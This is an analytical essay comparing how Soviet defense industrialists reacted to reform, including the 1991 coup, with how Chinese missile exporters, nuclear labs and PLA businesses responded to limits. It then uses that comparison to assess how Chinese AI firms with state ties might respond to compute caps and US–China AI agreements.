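Baklanov was born in Kharkov in 1932 and started work at 18 as a fitter in a military factory there. He later became chief engineer of an instrument plant, where he oversaw missile and spacecraft production. He joined the Ministry of General Machine Building as a deputy minister in 1976 and became minister in 1983. His promotion to Central Committee secretary in 1988 surprised people because he had little experience of party work. In the spring of 1991 he left that job to become first deputy chairman of the Defense Council, under Gorbachev.

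In public, Baklanov had been one of konversiya's most reasonable defenders. He wrote in 1989 that the government must first "think about the people" who had built the country's defenses, and in 1990 he told *Pravda* that he supported market forces and the retraining of workers. Ivashov believed that Baklanov had defended the program despite his convictions. That is plausible, but Ivashov was a Defense Ministry official speaking in September 1991, while his former minister was in prison, and he may have found it convenient to describe someone else as the secret hard-liner.

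The KGB and the armed forces did most of the practical planning for the coup. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, testified that he met KGB officials on 5 August and again on 16 August, when they drew up measures for a state of emergency. The next day Baklanov joined Kryuchkov, Yazov, Pavlov and several others at a KGB guesthouse in Moscow, where they agreed to confront Gorbachev. Tizyakov's part in these preparations is much harder to trace.

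On 18 August Baklanov and four other officials flew to Foros, in Crimea, where Gorbachev was on holiday, to ask him to endorse the state of emergency. Siegelbaum, in *The August Coup*, writes that Gorbachev angrily refused, but Baklanov insisted that Gorbachev had told them, "Go ahead, take measures." The plotters left Gorbachev isolated at his villa and announced that he was ill.

The next morning tanks entered Moscow. The GKChP quickly took over the powers of the Defense Council, Baklanov's own institution. That day Baklanov and Tizyakov sat beside Yanaev and Pugo at a televised press conference, where Yanaev's hands shook. Kryuchkov and Yazov, who controlled most of the forces the coup depended on, did not attend.

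Large crowds gathered around the Russian parliament to defend Yeltsin. An assault would probably have killed many of them, and during the night of 20–21 August Yazov ordered his troops to halt. Later on 21 August, Baklanov and Tizyakov flew to Foros with Kryuchkov and Yazov, but Gorbachev wouldn't see them. The authorities soon arrested Baklanov and Tizyakov.

The trial might have settled what Gorbachev had said on 18 August. Shortly before it opened in April 1993, Baklanov promised to give the details in court, in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Coup Leaders to Testify Gorbachev OKd Plot* (1993). He had reason to implicate Gorbachev. He and the other defendants faced long prison terms or even execution for treason, and showing that the president had approved their plan would have helped them greatly. Baklanov also despised Gorbachev so much that he avoided saying his name and spat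 when it slipped out.

A 1994 amnesty ended the case against Oleg Baklanov, according to The Moscow Times' *Oleg Baklanov, Last Soviet Coup Plotter, Dies* (2021). Gorbachev always denied having encouraged the plotters, but he was not neutral. According to The Moscow Times' *The Coup As Seen by Gorbachev* (1994), he thought his political future depended on how people explained the coup.

Even if Gorbachev did say "take measures", the phrase is ambiguous. He could have meant that the officials should take their proposal to the Supreme Soviet, or that they should go away and do as they liked. The plotters cut his telephone lines and claimed that he was ill, which suggests that they did not think they had his consent.

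### A putsch by the defense industry?

Teague argued on the first day of the coup that it represented "the naked interests of the Soviet military-industrial complex". All but one member of the GKChP, she wrote, had direct links with the armed forces, the secret police or the defense industry. Gorbachev's reforms had weakened these institutions, and the market would end their priority access to scarce resources. She thought none of the eight was there purely to represent the Communist Party. *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a large daily newspaper, reached a similar conclusion after the coup. It counted six of the eight members as servants of the military-industrial complex and called Baklanov the "real commander-in-chief of the economy". It also explained Pavlov's financial policy as an attempt to rescue the defense industry at the public's expense.

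Tizyakov's speech in December 1990 is better evidence for this view than most of what Teague and the newspaper offered. Tizyakov, the president of an association of defense plants, publicly demanded a state of emergency and a committee to run the country, and he was a member of such a committee during the August 1991 coup. But these ideas were circulating widely among opponents of reform that winter, so he may have been repeating the proposal rather than inventing it.

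The headcount is much less convincing, because it combines institutions that had often been in conflict. The Defense Ministry was the industry's demanding customer, and the KGB kept its own colonels inside the plants. Only two of the committee's eight members, Baklanov and Tizyakov, came from the defense industry, though no other institution clearly had more. Teague herself named Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo as the committee's "real powers", and none of them came from the industry.

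The list of defendants also points away from the industry. Of the 12 defendants in 1993, three had served in the KGB, including the head of presidential security and his deputy. Two were senior officers, and Baklanov and Tizyakov were still the only defense industrialists. Foye (1991), in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces*, concluded soon after the coup that Soviet officers had played a major role in it. Gorbachev called Kryuchkov the mastermind. He had reasons to blame a man who had betrayed him, but the planning meetings, the recording and Gorbachev's isolation at Foros all support his claim.

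The plotters could not have detained Gorbachev without the KGB or sent tanks into Moscow without Yazov. They do not seem to have needed anything comparable from weapons plants. Baklanov's support may have reassured them that the defense ministries would cooperate, and Tizyakov could claim to speak for hundreds of enterprises, which would have been useful if the GKChP had lasted long enough to need an economic policy. But if the industry had been behind the coup, more of it should have been involved.

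### The managers who stayed out

Some senior industrial officials supported the coup. Vladimir Shimko, the minister of the radio industry, lost his post because of it. Yet the director of KVANT, a radar plant under Shimko's ministry, said he had sent men to defend the Russian parliament. Silaev, the former aviation minister, was by then Yeltsin's prime minister and helped lead the resistance. Three days after the coup collapsed, he took charge of a new committee to manage the Soviet economy.

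Arkady Volsky, who became one of Silaev's deputies on that committee, led the Scientific and Industrial Union, the main rival to Tizyakov's association. He had worked for years at a Moscow car factory before joining the Central Committee staff in 1969, and many defense directors didn't consider him one of their own. Regional meetings of Tizyakov's association brought together the heads of the largest local plants, while Volsky's union might have a single scientist representing it there. But Volsky was much better connected in the Kremlin. Puchenkov notes that at a hostile Central Committee meeting in April 1991, Volsky criticized speakers who wanted to turn the proceedings into a personal case against Gorbachev without considering the effect on the party and the country.

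Volsky's union was dissatisfied with Gorbachev's policies. That same month its vice president, Alexander Vladislavlev, complained that political reform had gone so far that it was "almost destructive". He accused Gorbachev of being too weak and of dismantling the old system of management without replacing it. Tizyakov, who had also been a vice president of the union, could have said much the same. But Volsky's people were trying to build a "third force" in politics, and Volsky wanted privatization to leave managers with 51 percent of the shares. A director who expected to own most of his plant had less reason to fight for the ministry that controlled it.

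Other managers were preparing for a future without the ministries. By July 1991, one of the corporations that the Ministry of General Machine Building created to take over its work was already open. Many directors were looking for foreign partners. Sergei Kaysin, who coordinated the activities of Tizyakov's association, said that its president had gradually lost touch with the members. More and more of them thought that fighting the reforms would do them no good.

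Kaysin was speaking on 7 September 1991, so he too was explaining himself after a defeat. Command Economies Research observed that after the coup practically every defense manager claimed to be a democrat or a reformer. Some who later said they had opposed the GKChP had probably waited to see who would win. On 26 August the association's acting head, Kravtsov, proposed joining Volsky's union, which would have required the other leaders to resign. They refused, arguing that the world would take their resignations as proof that they had supported Tizyakov. They may have had something to hide, but they could have made the same argument if they were innocent.

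Waiting to see who won was very different from joining the coup. Nobody has shown that defense directors organized production, money or crowds for the GKChP, even in Sverdlovsk. The most accurate description is probably that two prominent industrialists joined a coup planned by the KGB and the armed forces, while most of their colleagues did nothing or avoided committing to either side.

### Arms control, conversion, the market or the Union?

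The evidence connecting the August 1991 coup to START is poor, even though Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July, less than three weeks earlier. In July 1990 Baklanov had told a party congress that further cuts in military production should wait for new disarmament treaties and for steps by the West. He was trying to slow the cuts, but he was also accepting treaties as a legitimate reason for making them. On the first day of the coup, the GKChP told foreign governments that the Soviet Union would honor its existing agreements. The plotters badly needed foreign recognition, so this promise is only weak evidence of their intentions. Still, if they had seized power to overturn START, they would have had good reason to promise less.

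Konversiya probably contributed to the resentment, but it doesn't explain why Baklanov acted when he did. He had supervised the program, and it protected most of what the ministries wanted to keep. By the summer of 1991, the collapse of supplies and Yeltsin's plans for the plants threatened the industry more than anything konversiya required.

Market reform seems to have mattered more to Tizyakov. According to Kaysin, Tizyakov always insisted that his association had been the first to support the transition to a market, but his biggest fear was private property. Command Economies Research attributes this professed support to party discipline. Tizyakov expected foreign investors and black-market millionaires to buy everything, since nobody else had money, and he kept repeating that state ownership guaranteed the country's strength abroad. His demand in December 1990 that Gorbachev slow the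 reforms supports this account and, unlike Kaysin's interview, dates from before the coup. After his release from prison, Tizyakov helped found several companies, including an insurance firm. He may have exaggerated his principles, or he may have adapted once private business was legal and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Baklanov's most likely motive was to prevent the breakup of the Union. Before the trial, he and the other defendants said they had been trying to preserve the Soviet Union. By 1993 that was also the most flattering explanation, because many Russians missed the Soviet Union but few missed the defense ministries. But the timing supports their account. *Pravda* published the Union Treaty on 15 August, and the plotters acted two days before Gorbachev was due to begin signing it. Yazov said he joined the plot because of the treaty.

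The breakup also threatened the industry directly, because its suppliers were scattered across the republics. Baklanov had spent his career in a network that linked Ukrainian plants to ministries in Moscow, and new borders would cut through it. Many managers who had stayed out of the coup shared this worry. On 16 September 1991 the directors of some of the largest enterprises invited the heads of the republics' parliaments to Kiev to discuss a customs arrangement that would keep parts moving between the republics.

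It is impossible to separate Baklanov's patriotism from his loyalty to the defense industry, and he may never have distinguished between them. He had accepted the INF Treaty, the 1989 cuts and konversiya while he still had ministries to run and a government that listened to him. The Union Treaty threatened both. Directors who expected Yeltsin's Russia to need their plants, or who hoped to own them, had a way to survive the change, but Baklanov was a former minister whose authority came entirely from the Soviet government, and he had much poorer prospects.

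## How Chinese state industries responded to earlier limits

China's own weapons makers are a closer guide than the Soviet ones to how Chinese state-linked firms, including AI developers, might react to limits. Between the late 1980s and about 2000, the Chinese leadership promised the United States it would stop selling certain missiles, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, and ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to give up its businesses. Missile exporters, weapons laboratories and army units all stood to lose something, and all had friends or colleagues in the bodies where the leadership made its decisions.

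### Conversion with customers

Chinese weapons plants began making civilian goods about a decade before konversiya, and in much better conditions. The PLA "reluctantly" joined the economic reforms of 1978 because its budget was falling, according to a summary of Mulvenon's *Soldiers of Fortune* (2000). The arms factories, which belonged to separate ministries, followed in the early 1980s as military orders declined. Medeiros and Gill's *Chinese Arms Exports* (2000) describes how NORINCO, the successor to the ministry that made tanks and artillery, moved many of its plants into vehicles, chemicals and optical goods. These plants could sell into a growing economy, while Soviet plants lost their orders just as their suppliers were failing. They could also keep making weapons for export, since Iran and Iraq, then at war, bought about $8 billion of Chinese arms during the 1980s. Chinese conversion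 also had failures. For example, the government bought Boeing and Airbus airliners rather than Chinese ones. China probably kept its conversion reversible, too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Administration Must Name Chinese Defense Companies in the United States* cites a 1994 book by party and defense-industry officials as evidence that China meant its converted companies to help improve military production, though Heritage was arguing for a tougher American policy.

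### Missile sales and the Foreign Ministry

The army and the factories shared an interest in exporting weapons. In 1984 the PLA's General Staff Department set up a trading company, Poly Technologies, to sell surplus arms. Poly's sales peaked at about $500 million in 1987. It took a commission and passed most of the profits to the army's logistics department, which used them to supplement the military budget. NORINCO and the missile exporter China Precision Machinery answered to the State Council, China's cabinet, and sometimes competed with Poly for customers. But Poly also asked NORINCO to make more weapons than the army needed so that Poly could sell the excess. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, it was the missile makers who had pressed their surplus on a doubtful defense minister.

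Poly had family connections to senior members of the government, and according to Medeiros and Gill, these connections made the company hard for the Foreign Ministry to control. The ministry often learned of sensitive sales only afterwards. In 1988 Poly sold DF-3 medium-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia, which then had no diplomatic relations with China. According to one account that Medeiros and Gill report, the ministry opposed the sale because it would damage relations with Washington. According to a later account, it supported the sale but wanted changes to limit the damage.

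In October 1987, the Reagan administration stopped relaxing its controls on technology exports to China because China was selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. Gill and Medeiros trace the dispute in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. Beijing did not admit to the sales, despite satellite photographs of the missiles at Chinese ports. In March 1988 it privately promised to end them, and Washington lifted its restriction. This benefited Chinese buyers of American technology, who were not necessarily the people losing the Iranian business.

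Agreement on ballistic missiles took longer. Six senior American officials visited China in 1991 alone to discuss them, and the United States twice imposed sanctions on China Precision Machinery over M-11 missiles for Pakistan. In 1992 China agreed in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which exporting countries restrict sales of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. James Baker, the US secretary of state, recalled that the Chinese side insisted on saying it "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. Baker suspected that this wording was Foreign Minister Qian Qichen's tactful way of admitting that someone in the defense establishment might cheat.

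China dropped a planned sale of M-9 missiles to Syria and Iran. But many analysts understood Beijing to be arguing that the M-11 fell outside the Missile Technology Control Regime because it carried 800 kilograms for 290 kilometers, and the regime's threshold was 300. With a lighter warhead, it would presumably have flown farther. China had also accepted the regime's guidelines without the annex of controlled components. Chinese companies reportedly sold Iran gyroscopes, accelerometers and computerized machine tools, all useful for building missiles, without technically breaking any Chinese promise.

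China did somewhat better at keeping the promises it made in 1997, the year of a summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton. That September Qian privately told Secretary of State Madeleine Albright that China would stop selling Iran C-801 and C-802 anti-ship cruise missiles. The CIA reported in 1998 that the sales had apparently ended. A year later an American newspaper, citing leaked intelligence, reported a Chinese contract to upgrade a different Iranian cruise missile, so the two governments may have understood the promise differently.

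Gill and Medeiros think American pressure worked best on nuclear trade with Iran, which China curtailed and perhaps ended. In return, the Clinton administration offered to activate a nuclear cooperation agreement dormant since 1985, so the nuclear industry could hope to gain something from the United States to replace its lost business in Iran. Missile exporters had instead gained relief from penalties, since China made its missile pledges of 1991 and 1992 in return for the lifting of American sanctions on China Precision Machinery and others. Washington sanctioned the company again in 1993.

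The Chinese government may have wanted some of the missile sales to go ahead, so they were not necessarily all cases of well-connected companies defying it. Cao Gangchuan, a general who played an important part in the Saudi deal, later became head of the PLA's armaments department and joined the Central Military Commission, the top military body. Leaders do not usually promote an officer for defying them. The government could also undo a sale when it chose to. In May 1999 a Chinese firm sold eight artillery rockets to Armenia, but after Azerbaijan protested, the deal was cancelled and the rockets were returned to China.

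On the other hand, Medeiros and Gill describe an illegal shipment of 2,000 AK-47 rifles to the United States in early 1997, which the leadership had no obvious reason to want. Poly's executive director said publicly that the General Staff Department did not always have to authorize small arms transfers. The most likely explanation is that lax control let the companies make some sales the leadership had not considered, while the leadership tolerated others, such as missile parts for Pakistan and Iran, because they served its foreign policy.

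In October 1997 China issued its first public regulations on military exports. They required licenses and restricted the trade to authorized companies, but they included no list of controlled items, and the government abolished the licensing committee the following year. An arms-control department created in 1997 gave the Foreign Ministry a stronger voice, though many of the department's staff were young and had to learn the subject on the job. In November 2000 China promised separate rules for missile technology, but it had still not issued them when the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reviewed China's record in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*.

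In *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros credits American diplomacy with a significant and lasting role in changing Chinese behavior. Weak demand for Chinese arms also helped. China's arms exports fell from $2 billion in 1990 to $500 million in 1998, about as much as Poly alone had sold in its best year. Medeiros and Gill attribute most of the fall to customers wanting more advanced weapons than China could make, especially after Iraq's low-technology arms, some of them Chinese, performed poorly in the Gulf War. Missiles were among the few Chinese weapons that foreign buyers were still eager to buy, so the exporters did lose some sales because of the promises. But by 1997 the leadership was restraining a much smaller trade than the one it had protected ten years earlier.

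### A last round of nuclear tests

China's nuclear weapons scientists prepared for a test ban ten years before their government signed one. Chinese testing had paused in 1985, around the time of the Soviet moratorium. In 1986, according to the US National Defense University Press (2015), the scientists warned the leadership that Washington and Moscow might agree on a ban. They proposed speeding up tests to finish their warhead designs before a ban. The Central Committee approved and funded the plan. In September 1988 the scientists successfully tested a neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, and put the design into what one of them called the "technology reserve".

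Soviet designers had similarly used the American missile-defense program to justify funding work they already wanted to do. The Chinese scientists' warning was also quite reasonable, since a country that expects to lose the right to test has good reason to test sooner. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty did open in January 1994.

The weapons establishment took part in those negotiations directly. Senior Colonel Zou Yunhua was a negotiator and technical expert on the Chinese delegation, according to the biographical note in her *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999). She came from the military commission that then supervised the defense industries. Qian Shaojun, the army's leading voice on arms control, was a nuclear physicist. Most Chinese diplomats had no special training in these subjects and must have depended on such colleagues much as Dobrynin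 had depended on Soviet generals. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, CISAC's summary of Zou's report on the talks, calls the delegation's attitude "serious and responsible". That is a participant's judgment, and it reveals little about the laboratories' side of the argument.

Gill and Medeiros report that China's military and scientific community had deep reservations about the treaty because it would constrain the modernization of the country's weapons. According to the Wisconsin Project (1999), which tracks weapons proliferation, China wanted smaller and more powerful warheads before it had to stop testing. A lighter warhead lets a missile fly farther or carry several warheads at once. The Congressional Research Service said such warheads would also suit mobile and submarine-launched missiles, which are harder to destroy in a first strike.

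The laboratories' needs were modest by superpower standards. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, put China's deployed force at about 80 warheads, all on land-based missiles. A leadership content with so few weapons could disappoint its designers more easily than one trying to match the United States.

Foreign pressure grew while the scientists were finishing their tests. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and some analysts believed that China called off another test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about possible environmental damage from the test site near their borders. After France finished its series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Beijing had called for disarmament for decades, so rejecting a treaty that nearly all developing countries supported would have been awkward.

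China tested for the last time in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty that year. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the United Nations vote on the text as 158 to 3. Japan began negotiating loans of about $5.3 billion late in 1996 and said the following March that it would restore its grants. Those benefits went to the country as a whole, while the weapons scientists received ten years' notice, extra money and a final series of tests as compensation.

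The treaty did not give them everything their government had asked for. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says each nuclear power had a strategy to protect its arsenal from the ban. After the text was adopted, China's chief disarmament negotiator, Sha Zukang, was disappointed that the nuclear powers had not promised not to use nuclear weapons first, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense research center. He also objected that a government could use its own intelligence, as well as data from the treaty's monitoring stations, to request an inspection. Neither complaint concerned the loss of testing, which China had by then accepted.

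China has announced no tests since 1996, but it has not ratified the treaty. The United States has not ratified it either (Arms Control Association, 2025), which gives Beijing a convenient reason to wait. The delay also makes it legally easier for China to resume testing. American officials have sometimes suggested that China tests in secret. One offered no evidence when he did so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* discusses similar accusations. If the accusations are true, the laboratories evaded the limit, but the public evidence is too weak to count against them.

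### The army's businesses

By the late 1990s the PLA ran between 10,000 and 15,000 enterprises, including farms, hotels and telecommunications companies. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), Mulvenon found that these enterprises had several advantages over civilian competitors, including free transport on military trucks and trains, cheap labor from soldiers, and avoided taxes. On 22 July 1998 Jiang, who led both the party and the Central Military Commission, ordered the army to stop all commercial activity. He appeared on television that night surrounded by the army's senior generals.

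According to a review of Mulvenon's book from ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, the leadership had made the decision a year earlier and planned to carry it out in 2000. Smuggling seems to have made carrying it out more urgent. In one account, Jiang was furious to learn that six military and police companies were smuggling so much oil that they threatened the state oil monopolies. In another, Premier Zhu Rongji accused an army company of evading 50 million yuan in taxes on a shipment of iron ore, and Jiang stepped in to support him.

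Mulvenon (2001), in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, found that the army was divided over the divestiture order. Senior commanders and combat units largely supported it because they were tired of corruption and wanted to concentrate on preparing for war. Logistics officers, enterprise managers and regional commanders resisted it because they would lose their main source of legal and illegal income. Mulvenon relied heavily on interviews in Beijing, where officers had reason to sound loyal, but the reported split is believable because the groups that resisted were the ones that stood to lose income.

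Even the supporters expected compensation. Nobody outside the negotiations knew how much the army would get, and the reported figures varied enormously.

| Origin of the figure | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong press, before the handover | 15–30 billion yuan a year |
| A later Hong Kong report | 50 billion yuan |
| US diplomats, on the government's offer | $1.2 billion |
| US diplomats, on the army's demand | $24 billion |
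| Army logistics department, December 1998 | 4–5 billion yuan a year |
| Amount reportedly in the 1999 budget | 3 billion yuan |

At about eight yuan to the dollar, the reported demand was nearly twice the official defense budget for 1999. It was presumably either an opening bid or a request for a one-time payment for everything the army was handing over.

The army got so little compensation partly because its logistics department had for years understated the enterprises' profits to reduce their taxes. Before the order, the department told Zhu that they earned 3.5 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion, a margin of just over 2 percent. The government accepted the figure and based the compensation on it. Officers complained in the official press, but they could hardly admit that they had been hiding income. In May 1999, while officials were drawing up longer-term budgets, NATO aircraft bombed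 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The military then got a much more generous plan, which Mulvenon attributes to the bombing.

Local units evaded the order in several ways. Some gave up their bankrupt companies and kept the profitable ones. Others moved a business under an institution that inspectors weren't checking, or passed it to a retired officer or somebody's relative. In December 1998 the leadership sent out four inspection teams of 30 people each. An audit early the next year found that the military had held back about 15 percent of its businesses. Some deadlines slipped to August.

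The military kept more of its businesses than Jiang's order had implied. *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional* (Mulvenon 2003) reports that 2,937 firms went to local governments and 3,928 closed, while 8,000 to 10,000 stayed with the military. That was more than half of the total, but most were small operations, such as farms that supported the troops, and the leadership had never meant to take them. The leadership also let the military keep some larger businesses, including an air force airline and 56 factories under the logistics department.

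Poly, which had caused the Foreign Ministry so much trouble, was another exception. The government broke up the group but kept its arms-trading business with the military, assigning it to the PLA's armaments department. Medeiros and Gill, writing in 2000, had thought Poly might lose its access to army stockpiles, although they expected its personal connections to survive.

Family connections also continued to protect some people. Zhu sent 300 investigators to the port of Xiamen in August 1999 to break up a smuggling ring that had allegedly used navy ships and docks. By one account, when he took evidence of military involvement to Admiral Liu Huaqing, one of the country's most senior officers, Liu told him to mind his own business. Liu's daughter and daughter-in-law were allegedly connected with the smugglers. Much of this comes from a Hong Kong book and may be exaggerated. But Mulvenon found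 few if any public indictments of military personnel, while civilian courts had condemned 14 officials to death by July 2002.

### Why the leadership got its way on some limits

The missile exporters evaded limits for years, while the nuclear laboratories stopped testing and the army gave up most of its commercial businesses. Compensation doesn't explain the difference very well. The army complied even though it received far less than it expected, and the nuclear scientists got their extra tests and money long before anyone could be sure they would accept a ban.

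How publicly the leadership committed itself probably mattered more. Jiang gave the divestiture order on national television and put his likely successor, Hu Jintao, in charge of enforcing it. China signed the test ban publicly at the United Nations. But the missile promises were mostly private, and some were only verbal. A company that sold guidance parts to Iran could plausibly say that no Chinese rule forbade it, and the government could say the same to Washington without embarrassing anyone at home.

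A nuclear explosion was also much harder to hide than a crate of gyroscopes. The missile trade offers the best evidence that the risk of detection mattered, because many of the same companies dealt with the same customers under the same leaders. China stopped selling Iran complete missiles, which American satellites could photograph, but its companies continued to sell parts. The promises were also clearer about complete missiles than about parts, so we can't be certain whether the companies were responding to the risk of detection or to the wording.

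Support within the organization helped in at least one case. Combat officers wanted the army to stop running businesses, so Jiang could rely on one part of the PLA to discipline another. Poly and the missile exporters had no such internal critics, and the Foreign Ministry, which disliked some of their sales, had little power over them until the late 1990s.

The leadership was also careful about what it asked people to give up. Divestiture took hotels and trading companies away from the army but did not affect the weapons factories, which answered to the State Council. The export promises restricted sales to foreign customers, but the PLA could still buy the same missiles. Even the test ban, the most serious of these limits for weapons makers, let the laboratories keep designing warheads as long as they didn't explode them.

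## Chinese AI firms' ties to the state and their likely responses to limits

A cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build an AI model, would restrict development itself, unlike the nuclear test ban. It would also apply to a much more varied group than the Soviet weapons plants, nearly all of which belonged to nine ministries. China's AI developers include subsidiaries of state-owned telephone companies, a speech-recognition firm whose largest shareholder is one of those companies, and a laboratory that a hedge fund set up and paid for.

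### Who owns the developers

State-owned groups are the closest match to the Soviet ministries. China Telecom and China Mobile develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The central government controls both, and the Communist Party chooses their top executives. In 2024 China Telecom said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. But both companies earn most of their money from phone and internet service, so AI matters much less to them than missiles did to the Ministry of General Machine Building.

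None of the five developers below is a state-owned group in this sense.

| Firm | Kind of tie | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Private in form, central to state policy | Employees hold shares through a trade union committee, and its chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's |
| iFlytek | State investor | China Mobile is the largest shareholder, with about a tenth of the shares |
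| Zhipu | State investors | Funds belonging to several city governments have bought stakes |
| Alibaba | Private, with a special state share in a subsidiary | A state internet fund took 1 percent of one of its media businesses in 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Private, subject to licensing | The hedge fund High-Flyer financed its early years |

Huawei's relationship to the state is the hardest to classify. Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded it in 1987, and the company says its employees own it. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that the state might effectively own Huawei, because a trade union committee holds most of its shares and Chinese trade unions answer to a federation led by the party. Huawei rejected this. Its importance to the government is clearer than its ownership, because Beijing can hardly do without American chips unless Huawei's Ascend chips succeed.

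iFlytek grew out of a state university in Hefei and sells speech recognition and other software to schools, hospitals and the police. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhipu also came out of a university, Tsinghua in Beijing, and joined the same blacklist in January 2025, when Washington said its research was helping to modernize China's military. A year later it sold shares in Hong Kong. Its city investors therefore share the company with ordinary shareholders, who want it to make money.

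Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and most of its business is online shopping and cloud computing. The special share gives the state a small stake in a subsidiary and, usually, a say over its board and content. Such shares are mainly a tool for controlling online media, so Alibaba's is weak evidence of who directs its AI research. The state is not known to hold such a share in DeepSeek. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping in early 2025, and the press reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

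All five companies operate under rules that apply whether or not the state owns shares in them. Chinese law requires companies to let party members organize at work, and large firms such as Alibaba have party committees. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government can therefore already stop a public release, but the rule exempts research and development that is not offered to the public, and it does not limit the size of the models that firms train.

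The state's shareholding in a firm is a poor guide to how much control the government has over it. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder had criticized them, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. They could do both without a seat on the board. Ownership probably matters more for a firm's influence on the government, because a state-owned group reports to officials who help make policy, while DeepSeek needs an invitation to speak to them.

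### Who sells AI to the army

The best public data on military sales comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices named 1,560 winning organizations, and the study looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

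According to CSET, 11 of the 15 organizations that won the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. But close to three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won more than one contract, or about 250, were "nontraditional vendors" that reported no state ownership. The study did not classify the other 1,222 organizations, which won only one contract each.

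Both parts of this finding are easy to exaggerate. The study counts contracts, and one contract for a command system could be worth more than a hundred for office software. The firms described their own ownership, so some could have state money invested through a fund. The most secret work presumably never appears in a public notice, and the army probably gives more of it to the old state suppliers. So the 250 vendors are good evidence that private firms can sell AI to the army, but much weaker evidence that the army depends on them.

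The army seems to want more such suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's requests for proposals, which include systems for recognizing people by their faces or the way they walk, and tools for recovering deleted data and for making and detecting faked video. The requests are surprisingly explicit for such sensitive equipment, which CSET thinks probably reflects an effort to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry. Soviet ministries didn't need to advertise because they already knew which bureau would get the job.

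A developer's models can also reach the army without the developer's involvement. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run the models. 100 Trust, a private computer company in Taiyuan, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing them. It holds clearance for classified projects, but the army barred it from procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. Because other companies can install the models, contract notices for DeepSeek systems don't establish that DeepSeek itself works for the army. A senior American official claimed in June 2025 that it did, without publishing evidence. That November, a White House memo reported in the press accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets, which Alibaba denied.

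Military sales are probably a small part of all five firms' business. The Votkinsk missile plant, by contrast, needed a subsidy to make baby carriages. If a treaty banned military uses of AI, Alibaba would still have its retail and cloud businesses.

### What the firms have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They were supposed to publish their plans by February 2025, but Zhipu does not seem to have met the deadline.

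In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organized by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior, protect data and be more open about what their systems can do. The text did not include the Seoul promise to stop if the risks were too high.

The companies had little to lose by signing either document, since neither came with inspectors or penalties. The domestic one is still useful evidence about how Chinese firms behave, because state-supported and purely private developers signed the same text at the same time through a body close to the government. We would expect this if the state can bring firms into line fairly easily when they have little at stake. But we can't infer from it how they would respond to a limit that made them lose a year's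 work.

### The talks with Washington

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table" rather than producing anything immediate. President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

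By September some American AI companies were asking for slower development and common safety standards. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), citing an Axios story, reports that China's Foreign Ministry rejected the calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic. The Trump administration had also refused to slow down, so neither government was asking its companies to do so.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the new dialogue's first session in New York that month. They held it within the existing trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which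 are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" instead of "in November".

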